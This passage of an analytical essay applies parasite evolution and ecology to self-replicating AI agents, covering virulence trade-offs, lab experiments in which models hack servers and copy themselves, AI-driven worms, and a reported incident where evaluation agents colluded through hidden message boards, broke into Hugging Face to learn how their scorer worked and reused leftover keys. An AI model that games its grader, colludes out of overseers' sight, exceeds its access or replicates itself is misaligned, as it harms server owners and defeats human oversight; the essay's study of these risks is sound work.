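Defenders can sometimes avoid the race. Rats that all die within a few weeks leave no resistant offspring, which is one advantage of eradication over long-term control. Defenders can also target something the agents need. An agent may invent a new kind of fraud every day, but it still needs chips and electricity, so regulators could require cloud companies to identify their customers without having to anticipate each new fraud.

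If the agents still improved too quickly for people to respond, the defenders would need AI systems that improved just as quickly. People would then depend on one population of AI agents to control another, and could not safely switch off the defensive agents until they had dealt with the original ones.

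## Whether spreading replicators evolve to do less harm

Defenders would have an easier task if AI agents became less harmful as they spread. Experiments never confirmed a universal trend of this kind in parasites, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*. Biologists long expected one because a parasite that kills its host loses its food and shelter. They call the harm a parasite does to its host "virulence", and the expectation that it will fade the "avirulence hypothesis". The paper reports that critics raised important objections to this hypothesis from the 1940s onwards.

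The hypothesis doesn't account for what a parasite can gain by doing harm. A virus that multiplies faster makes its host sicker, but it may also put more copies into each cough or mosquito bite. If it infects two new hosts before the old one dies, it will outnumber a milder strain that doesn't kill its host but infects only one new host.

### The trade-off theory

The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May set out this trade-off in 1982. They measured a parasite's success by the number of new hosts one infection reaches while uninfected hosts are plentiful. This number is the rate of spread multiplied by how long the infection lasts. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* explains that the rates of spread and recovery both depend on how deadly the parasite is.

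Let *h* be the rate at which infected hosts die of the infection, and *d* the rate at which infections end for any other reason, such as recovery or removal by people. An infection then lasts 1/(*d* + *h*) on average. Suppose that spread rises with the square root of harm, so that four times the harm only doubles the spread. Success is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{h}}{d+h}$$

As *h* increases, the top of this fraction grows at a proportional rate of 1/(2*h*) and the bottom at 1/(*d* + *h*). The two rates are equal when *h* = *d*, so success peaks there. More harm increases success up to that level, then reduces it because the host dies too soon.

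The most successful level of harm therefore rises with *d*. The table shows the number of new infections each infection causes, which is the formula's value multiplied by 1.4. A strain persists only if that number is at least 1.

| Harm *h*, per day | Slow removal (*d* = 0.1) | Fast removal (*d* = 0.4) | Removal that rises with harm (*d* = 0.1 + 3*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 1.11 |
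| 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 1.77 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Under slow removal, the strain with a harm of 0.1 does best. Fast removal would eliminate that strain, but one four times as harmful would persist. If people remove the most harmful infections first, the original strain also dies out, but the one that persists is only a quarter as harmful as the original. *Death is overrated* proposes that detection may have the same effect in nature, so that visible harm can put a parasite at a disadvantage even if the parasite seldom kills.

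Shutting down every unauthorised AI agent, harmful or not, would correspond to the fast-removal column. Dean Ball's proposal to blacklist criminal agents while letting law-abiding ones trade is closer to the last column. It would favour agents that do less harm, but also agents that hide the harm they do.

The result depends on how spread rises with harm. If extra harm brings no extra spread, the best level of harm is zero and the old hypothesis is right. If spread rises in direct proportion to harm, success keeps rising with *h*, so harm has no upper limit. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* explains that the theory assumes diminishing returns, an intermediate case in which the parasite evolves to do some harm, but less than it could.

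Not all real parasites fit this central assumption. *The Relationship of Within-Host Multiplication and Virulence in a Plant-Virus System* reports that a virus of thale cress did not do more damage when it multiplied more. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, reviewed tests of the theory and found some notable successes but a poor connection between the models and the data.

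### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

The best-known test began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus against introduced European rabbits. The virus causes little more than a skin growth in its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which killed tens and perhaps hundreds of millions of them within a few months. Over several decades, researchers collected the virus from the field and injected it into laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the results below, and the figure for the first two years comes from *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*.

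| Period | Effect on laboratory rabbits |
|---|---|
| At release in 1950 | Killed 99.8% |
| Within two years | The commonest strains killed 90–99% |
| 1951–1980 | Most strains killed 60–95% |
| 1990s | Highly lethal strains, some of which killed faster than the original |
| 2012–2015 | Mixed, but three of five strains in one trial killed every rabbit |

The early decline fits the trade-off. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, and the original strain killed in 10 to 12 days, which left the insects little time to spread it. The strains that replaced it were milder, and rabbits infected with them typically lived for 17 to 28 days. These strains took over even though people were still releasing the original. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes how Anderson and May used the rabbit data to show that the virus spread best at an intermediate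 level of harm. Deadlier strains caused longer infections in the rabbits that survived, but they killed more rabbits.

Meanwhile the wild rabbits evolved resistance. Ian Marshall and Frank Fenner tested rabbits from one district with a single strain, and reported in 1958 that the share it killed had fallen from about 90% to about 25% after seven outbreaks. Most of the improvement in wild rabbits' survival may therefore have come from this resistance, which spread as rabbits without it died, rather than from changes in the virus.

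Rabbits' resistance probably made the virus more dangerous again. In laboratory rabbits that had not been selected for resistance, the strains that spread best killed 50–70%, yet deadlier strains predominated in the field. Kerr and colleagues suggest that resistance may explain the difference. A resistant rabbit can control a mild infection early, which means a larger *d* in the formula above. Kerr and colleagues interpret the lethal strains of the 1990s as the virus's response in an arms race with its host. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* also considers it likely that resistance selected for a deadlier virus.

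Many modern strains kill by suppressing the immune system so thoroughly that bacteria overrun the body, and Kerr and colleagues warn that their severity grades are not directly comparable with the early ones. Modern strains also vary in severity. In the trial that included the three most lethal ones, five of the six rabbits given a much milder strain were still eating and drinking when the researchers ended the test on day 19.

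Other diseases have become more harmful from the start. In 1994 a bacterium from poultry began causing severe eye infections in North American house finches. Dana Hawley and colleagues tested stored samples and found in 2013 that the bacterium had become more virulent after establishing itself in the east of the continent, and again after doing so in the west.

### Invaders that evolve to spread faster

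Anderson and May's measure of success applies best to a parasite that has already spread through its hosts. While it is still spreading, speed matters more, because a copy made today can start making its own copies tomorrow. With the figures used above, a new infection multiplies at a daily rate of 1.4√*h* − *h* − *d*, which is highest when *h* is 0.49, whatever *d* is. Under slow removal, the early stage of an epidemic would favour a strain nearly five times as harmful as the one that does best later. Evolution towards mildness may not begin until uninfected hosts become scarce, when much of the damage has already happened.

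Cane toads show how an expanding population can speed itself up. Their front moved across Australia at about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, and later at more than 50. Ben Phillips and colleagues found in 2006 that toads with longer legs moved faster and were the first to reach new areas. In 2010 they raised the offspring of toads from different regions under the same conditions, and those whose parents came from the front travelled farther, so the difference was at least partly inherited.

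Richard Shine, Gregory Brown and Phillips call the mechanism "spatial sorting". The fastest toads in each generation end up together at the front, so they breed with each other and some of their young are faster still. This sorting happens even if speed doesn't help a toad leave more offspring over its life. It can also harm the toads, and some large toads near the front develop arthritis of the spine.

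Jennifer Williams, Bruce Kendall and Jonathan Levine tested the effect in 2016 with small plants in rows of pots. They let the plants evolve in some rows and prevented evolution in others by replacing each generation. After six generations, the evolving populations had spread 11% farther than the others where the pots stood close together, and about three times as far where the gaps were widest.

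The same sorting could occur among AI agents that vary. The agents that copied themselves fastest would be the first to reach each newly opened data centre or newly discovered flaw, and their copies would be nearest to the next opportunity. Slower agents that did less damage might last longer in any one place, but faster ones would keep taking new space before they arrived.

### Breeding and wild selection

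In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which is reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection favors whichever systems are best at persisting and spreading. Selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

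Part of the evidence comes from Tierra, a simulated world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how the programs evolved strategies that nobody had written into them. Parasites appeared that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats invaded them.

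The paper's most important claim for people trying to keep agents in check is that imperfect control selects for agents that can escape it. A containment measure that works only partly "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", according to a passage that Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Antibiotics, for example, select for resistant bacteria by killing the others.

Suppose that defenders shut down 90% of a million agents each month, and that each survivor sets up four more copies. The population halves every month and should be gone in about 20 months. But suppose ten of the agents have a feature that lets half of them survive each month instead of a tenth. After seven months, fewer than 14,000 agents are left and the campaign appears to be working, but about 6,000 of them have the feature. The population passes a million again in month 13. This rebound happens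 only if a suitable variant exists or arises before the last agent is gone.

Evading removal is also different from doing harm, since an agent might survive by using so little of a hijacked machine's power that the owner never notices. But according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three authors expect harm because AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The paper recommends keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control.

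In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued that selection need not produce selfish AI. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2023 that competition between companies would favour selfish systems over humans. Boudry and Friederich replied that it matters who controls reproduction. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked them or not letting them breed. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because developers decide which ones to keep and release. This doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight, but the result would reflect what the breeders wanted.

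Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers breed animals for milk or fur, which don't affect whether the animals can escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which does affect whether an AI can. They add that anyone can copy and modify freely available models, so nobody controls the breeding. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly better without becoming harder to control, and that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. His chess example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas the agents at issue can write software and spend money. His point about many breeders is stronger, but it only means that the harm would come from traits people wanted, such as skill at fraud.

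The two sides mostly agree about wild selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that reproduced without supervision, or "went feral", could be a grave danger. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral at some point, by accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses, and proposes using obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, he cites two precedents for this expectation: parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and viruses often become less lethal.

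Both precedents are less reassuring than they seem. The first is weaker for parasites that can live on other hosts, as the chytrid fungus can. Australia's rabbits survived myxomatosis as a population, but few people would accept a similar outcome for humans. Boudry also concedes that humans drove several large mammals extinct, but he answers that those animals were far less intelligent than their hunters, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs on our side. Those domesticated AIs would protect people only as long as they kept up with the feral ones.

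A reader of Boudry's essay gave a different reason for optimism. Feral dogs descend from dogs that people bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI would likewise start with whatever traits its developers had trained into it. Those traits could matter a good deal at first, particularly if the agents varied little, but they would offer less protection after many generations in which ruthless variants left more copies.

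The two sides disagree most about timing. Boudry says current systems remain domesticated, noting that even self-improving coding agents compete on tests that people set. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one without explicit prompting and in the other by exploiting flaws in the target machines. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue it could allow wild selection to begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

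### Inheritance in AI and in organisms

Evolution requires variation that offspring inherit. A snake that learns to avoid toads cannot pass that lesson on through its eggs. An AI agent that learned how to get past an identity check could save the method in a file or retrain its weights, and every later copy would have it. It could also send the method to agents that were not its copies. If one agent in 10,000 had a useful trick and its copies doubled in number each month relative to the other agents, the trick would take about 13 months to reach half the population by copying alone, but agents could send it to the whole population in an afternoon.

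Bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance in a similar way. Müller and his co-authors think such borrowing is one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. Boudry and Friederich argue instead that natural selection "loses traction" when improvements pass freely between lineages. Both can be right, because sharing makes it harder to trace success to a line of descent but helps the whole population adapt. A population that adapts quickly is hard to control, whether or not the process is strictly Darwinian.

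Organisms also have to wait for useful mutations, most of which arise without regard to need. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the suggestion that a language model could predict what it needed to replicate, then find and add the code. Boudry and Friederich point out that such agents would be directing their own evolution, which might not make them selfish. Unlike blind selection, agents with foresight could choose restraint. But if only some agents held back, the others would still leave more copies unless something punished them.

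Digital copying can instead prevent evolution, because exact copies give selection no variation to act on. Computers can check a copied file against the original and discard it if a single digit differs. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation. Exact copies of an AI's weights would have the same tendencies, so they could not evolve to be more or less harmful. They might also share the same weakness, in which case one good defence could stop them all.

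Agents with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, tools and saved notes, and copies can inherit those differences. Freely available models vary more, because people retrain them for many purposes. An agent that rents access to a company's model cannot change the weights, and the company can replace them for every user at once. How far a population could evolve would depend on which kinds of models its agents used.

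### When restraint would pay

The clearest way to favour less harmful replicators is to make each one's spread depend on the survival of its own host. Sharon Messenger, Ian Molineux and James Bull tested this in 1999 with a virus that slows the growth of bacteria without killing them. The virus could spread by infecting new bacteria or by passing to the descendants of bacteria it had already infected. They allowed new infections only at intervals, which were eight times as long in one group of cultures as in the other. The virus in the long-interval group depended more on its host's growth and evolved to do less harm.

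An AI agent would be in a similar position if it could run only on the machines of one household or business and make copies only when that owner prospered. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a closer tie, in which parents pass the contents of their AI devices to their children, so AI variants that helped a family thrive would have more descendants. The tie would have to last, because an agent that could move to another server would lose little by ruining its owner, much as a virus loses little by killing a host after spreading to another.

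AI agents would not evolve to do less harm just because they depend on people in general. Suppose 1,000 competing agents live off the same economy, and one of them passes up a fraud worth $10,000. If this preserves $50,000 of future income that all the agents share equally, the agent that held back gets only $50 of it, and another agent may commit the fraud anyway. Biologists expect the same problem when several strains infect one host, since a strain that spares the host mainly leaves more for its rivals. Each agent would have to lose out from the harm it did itself, because harmful agents were targeted for removal or because it depended on particular people it could not easily replace.

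## What self-replicating AI agents would live on, and who else needs it

A self-replicating AI agent needs processors with enough memory to hold its model, electricity, a network connection and usually money and an account with a cloud company. People need food, water, shelter, breathable air and a mild climate, and agents use almost none of these directly. But the shops, hospitals and water companies that people depend on also need electricity, computers and electronic payments.

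Nobody has measured the niche overlap between people and AI agents, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Resource | Overlap now | Overlap if agents controlled mines, factories and power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Moderate, since agents bid against businesses and public services | Low, since agents could make their own |
| Electricity | Low worldwide, high near clusters of data centres | High, unless agents built a separate supply |
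| Money | Moderate, since agents compete for work and may steal | Low, since agents would buy little from people |
| Accounts and networks | Moderate | Low |
| Land, water and metals | Low | High |
| Food, air and climate | Almost none | Little direct competition, but heavy industry could damage all three |

If self-replicating AI agents controlled physical production, more of their competition with people would be over things people cannot live without, such as land and water. Processors are different because people lived without them for nearly all of human history. The shift would be dangerous because, under the coexistence condition, a weaker competitor can survive a large difference in ability only if the two competitors' needs overlap little.

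Averages can also hide local conflicts. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but in Virginia, which has the largest cluster, the share was already about a quarter in 2023.

### The cost of running one agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on agents that support themselves, gives a simple test of whether an agent can pay its way. The agent's expected income must at least cover the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

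*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one A100, an older data-centre chip, at $1–2 an hour. That chip can run a capable small model that anyone can download. A larger one needs two newer H100 chips, which together rent for $5–8 an hour. The rough budget below uses the middle of each range and a month of 730 hours. It assumes that defenders shut down a fifth of the agents each month and that every new copy starts with a month's costs in reserve.

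| Per agent, per month | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for chips | $1,100 | $4,700 |
| Other costs (assumed) | $200 | $300 |
| Income needed to keep running | $1,300 | $5,000 |
| Income needed to replace lost agents too | $1,560 | $6,000 |
| Income needed to double the population every month | $2,860 | $11,000 |

An agent that earned $1,400 a month could survive indefinitely if nobody shut it down, but a population of such agents would shrink. Each could save $100 a month towards a copy that costs $1,300, so it would make one about every 13 months, while the average agent would last five months.

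The small model's break-even level of $1,300 a month is about the same as the official 2025 US poverty line for a person living alone. Agents do not yet have an obviously lower break-even level than people, and hundreds of millions of people live on far less. But an agent can work all 730 hours in a month, at a cost of $1.78 an hour, and one chip can often serve several agents at once. If ten agents shared the chip and its rent, each would need $310 a month.

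The strongest models cost much more to run. *The Next Ecology* (2026) estimates that the hardware for one costs about a million dollars. Spread over four years, that is about $21,000 a month before electricity, so the expense would make sense only for a large group of agents or a very profitable one.

An agent can also run more cheaply by leaving the model with the company that sells access to it and copying only its own instructions and notes to an ordinary rented server. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy such servers and set up copies of themselves, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. A person starts the first one. The test ran working code in a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so it showed how the agents handled the purchases but not whether real customers would support them.

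Electricity is a small part of the budget. If the A100, the rest of its server and the cooling together draw 0.7 kilowatts, they use about $51 of electricity a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million such agents would draw 700 megawatts, less than one large nuclear reactor supplies. A billion would use about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates.

Power is a small share of an agent's costs, so agents could outbid households for it. If a shortage raised the price from 10 cents to 50 cents a kilowatt-hour, the agent's monthly costs would rise by about 16%, from $1,300 to $1,500. The bill for a home that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the American average, would rise from $90 to $450.

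### Replication in the laboratory

An agent that takes over other people's machines avoids the rent. Researchers have tested this on isolated networks, and success rates have risen quickly.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, measured the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself one at a time, so no agent had to complete the whole sequence. Air and colleagues report that the best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

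In 2026, Air and colleagues tested the full sequence by instructing agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they installed a freely available Qwen model instead.

| Model | Working copies |
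|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 |

These counts leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent. Anyone can also retrain a freely available model to stop refusing.

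The copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and, after a single instruction, spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. But in a larger series of trials, the bigger Qwen model succeeded in only 10 of 114 attempts at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third.

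If each attempt took an hour and succeeded a third of the time, one agent would become about 1,000 within a day if suitable targets never ran out, but they probably would. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have powerful enough chips, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can exploit. Such servers are still a small share of the total, but smaller models and wider use of AI chips are making them more common.

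A worm can also spread to machines that are too weak to run a model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto and other institutions, describes a worm whose copies on weak machines send their queries to a model running on a stronger machine. Unlike Code Red, it works out a separate attack for each target. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it reached an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%.

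The worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first, then slowed once it had infected most of the network and the machines left were mostly hard to infect. This resembles a population reaching its carrying capacity, but nobody was removing copies, so the experiment cannot show where growth and removal would balance. The model also ran on a shared pool of chips in these runs, so growth did not depend on capturing machines powerful enough to run it. In a separate test of that ability, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

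Both laboratories made their targets easy to break into. Every machine had at least one known type of flaw, and none had the software that companies use to detect and block intruders. Air and colleagues also told their agents which machine to attack and left login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with many secure ones, and its owners might notice large transfers of data or unexpected use of their chips, though perhaps not soon. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for company networks, while their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy.

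The researchers told the agents to spread, so these experiments measured ability. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been told to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck worked out how to leave messages in a shared software store, and others found the messages and replied.

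*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, covers the period up to 13 July. It estimates that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

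Agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face server processes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also took over an application that another company's customer was running on a cloud service, and used it as a base for further attacks.

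Even with that much access, the agents made no copies of their model, and OpenAI kept paying for the processors that ran it. Ecologists would call the group a sink population, meaning one that relies on newcomers because it doesn't reproduce enough to replace its losses. The group grew when running agents discovered the message board and when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. It shrank after many runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

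The agents also did not put their own survival first. METR found that some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, to give the other agents useful information, and that some of those runs crashed or ended early. A population under strong selection for persistence would probably contain fewer such volunteers.

The agents' knowledge and tools survived better than the agents themselves. OpenAI took the software store offline on 5 July, after an earlier group had broken into it, and rebuilding it wiped that group's message board. New agents had a replacement board running on 8 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Such a population can recover even if none of its members survives, as long as new agents keep arriving and find what the old ones left.

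The earlier group had also overused a resource it depended on. Its heavy activity caused the store to stop working on 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI shut down the main model after discovering the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, warns of agents that stay hidden inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to detect them. In August 2026, she thought leading models would probably be able to do this within six months. Such agents would pay no rent, and the company would keep buying them better hardware.

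### Programs that evict their rivals

Malicious programs already compete for machines, and some remove each other. In 2004 the Netsky worm deleted two rivals, MyDoom and Bagle, from the computers it infected. The Mirai worm, which took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak in 2016, shut down other malicious programs, including other versions of itself. In 2019 the security company Intezer described two criminal groups competing to mine cryptocurrency on the same cloud servers. One group's program searched for the other's and removed it.

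Ecologists call this interference competition, in which rivals attack or exclude each other instead of just using up a shared supply. It is worthwhile when the supply is small. Two mining programs on one processor each get about half of its output, so a program that removes its rival roughly doubles its income.

AI agents could have a stronger reason to remove rivals, because large models need so much memory. Qwen3.6-27B fills about 54 gigabytes at its usual precision, so an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold only one copy. Several agents could share that copy, but an agent using a different model would have to find another chip or remove the first model. Competition may therefore be strongest between agents built on different models.

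Copies of one agent can avoid fighting over machines. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that each copy reserved a target before attacking it and skipped machines that another copy already held. The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed rules, including signals to hold or stop, but these did not always work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's complaint that another group was blocking its work on the captured servers and had ignored requests to pause.

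This rivalry supports the prediction that crowding would limit the number of agents, but it does little for the machines' owners. When one mining program replaces another, the number of hijacked servers stays the same. Some intruders close the flaw they came in through, which protects the machine from the next intruder but not from the one already there. Competition could therefore limit the number of agents to what the available machines can support without reducing the total damage.

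### How many agents could earn a living

People who expect few independent agents and people who expect many disagree mainly about how much money such agents could make. Suppose that all of them together can earn *R* a month and that each costs *c* a month to run. If they spend everything on running more agents, their number levels off at

$$K = \frac{R}{c}$$

One argument in the comments on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* is that independent agents would be few because companies running the same models would take nearly all the work. Say a company can sell an hour of a model's work for $1.20, while an independent agent needs $1.78 to break even. If the agent matched the company's price, it would lose 58 cents an hour, or about $420 a month, and savings of $5,000 would last it about a year. With enough companies in the market, *R* from lawful work would fall close to zero.

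This is a good argument, but the difference in costs may be smaller than assumed. Independent agents can rent chips from the same cloud companies as other small businesses, and they have no investors to pay. They might also find a few customers who value something other than price. Dean Ball guesses that ordinary online work would pay agents only enough to subsist, which would leave little for making copies.

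Crime is harder to rule out as a source of income. Another commenter on the post notes that legitimate automated businesses will not use up the opportunities for fraud. The reply is that criminal gangs would run their own agents more cheaply. That may be true, but gangs did not drive one another out of fraud before AI, and an agent can find victims without having the lowest costs.

METR examined this possibility in 2024. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a short summary of the analysis, reports that rogue agents could earn significant revenue from existing scam markets and obtain a lot of computing power illegitimately. Shutting down hidden groups of agents would probably be impractical. Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 scenario *Rogue Replication Timeline* also imagines large rogue populations, but a scenario cannot show how likely they are.

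Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to criminals who impersonated a colleague or supplier by email to obtain a payment. If agents took 5% of that, they would have $140 million a year, enough to support about 9,000 agents running the small model at $15,600 a year each. If costs fell by nine-tenths, the same income would support 90,000. By this rough estimate, METR's conclusion that scams could finance a large population is plausible on cost, provided the agents can commit the fraud, launder the money and keep their accounts open. Banks and police would have a strong motive to stop them.

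Despite its findings, METR made a separate test threshold for this threat a lower priority and focused on agents' general ability to adapt and act alone. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide on releases.

Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection of stolen hardware costs the attacker nothing, so *c* is close to zero. The number of agents would then depend on how many machines they could capture and how quickly owners cleaned or patched them.

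Even if companies kept independent agents scarce, people looking for the same work would gain little. A worker who cannot live on $1.20 an hour loses the job whether the agent that takes it belongs to a company or to nobody. People would have more control over a company's agents than over independent ones, since they can tax, regulate or sue the company.

### If machines made their own parts

So far, AI agents can run only on hardware that people make. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, considers what would follow if AI systems no longer needed people for this. His argument, which he calls "substrate-needs convergence", goes roughly as follows:

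1. Hardware wears out, so an AI system that maintained itself would have to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. Its parts would vary, and those whose side effects helped produce more such parts would become more common.
3. Machines tolerate temperatures, pressures and chemicals that would kill people.
4. The machines would therefore gradually change the planet to suit their own production, beyond what people can survive.
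5. No control system could detect and correct all of these side effects, and the harmful ones it missed would be the ones that spread.

Ellen cites a colleague's estimate that this would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. The estimate is based on general considerations, such as how quickly factories can make new hardware, rather than on measured rates.

By his argument, having different needs from machines would not necessarily protect people. Two species that need different things compete less, but one can still ruin the other's habitat, as the beavers did in Tierra del Fuego. Machines could likewise make a place unlivable without needing anything that people use.

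The fifth step is much less certain. A critic of Ellen's replied that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection, and that AI systems could check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Ellen answered that checking a file for errors is far easier than tracking the physical side effects of a whole industry. He is right about that, but it does not show that control must fail. A system would have to keep the damage within limits people could survive, which does not require catching every side effect. Chip factories also need very clean air and water, so machines would not benefit from every kind of pollution.

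Growth could cause the same conflict without any gradual selection of parts. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If machines used 60 times as much and got it from nuclear power, they would release about 2.4 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use growing by 10% a year from today's total would reach that level in about 43 years. Solar power would add less heat but take more space. At 20 watts per square metre, a good average for a solar farm over day and night, solar farms would cover about 40% of the world's land, and farming already uses roughly a third of the world's land.

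## Models in which human and AI populations depend on each other

AI agents still depend on people for chips, power stations and repairs, and some writers hope that this dependence will lead them to treat people well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces this hope to the writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would be kind to people because they could not exist without them. Several recent papers model this idea mathematically, and most find that dependence protects people only under narrow conditions.

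### When one partner stops needing the other

In a mutualism, both partners do better than they would without each other. Such partnerships often break down when one partner can get what it needs another way. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. The cell shelters its mitochondria, and they supply it with energy from food and some essential chemical parts. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had picked up bacterial genes that let them make the essential parts without mitochondria, and then lost their mitochondria.

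Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites this case and uses bargaining theory to argue that people could lose their place in the same way. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargain failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI existed.

Suppose people and an AI divide a fixed supply of resources, and the AI has made resources five times as productive when people use them. People then need only a fifth of the supply to be as well off as they were before. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up resources only in return for what people add to its output. If it could produce 60% as much without them, their cooperation is worth up to 40% of the supply, so a deal that leaves people better off is possible. If it could produce 90% as much, their cooperation is worth at most 10%, and no such deal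 exists. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much of its output the AI could produce alone, and only indirectly on its capability.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with a strong bargaining position would pay people only enough to keep them working. It would pay even less if several groups could supply the same thing, because they would undercut one another. People could also demand better terms by threatening to cause the AI losses, but a loss of a fixed size matters less to an AI that produces more.

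Mohseni accepts that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone, and that people would then keep what they had. But the relationship would no longer be mutualism, and an AI that wanted more land or energy could still outbid people for it.

### Helpfulness as insurance

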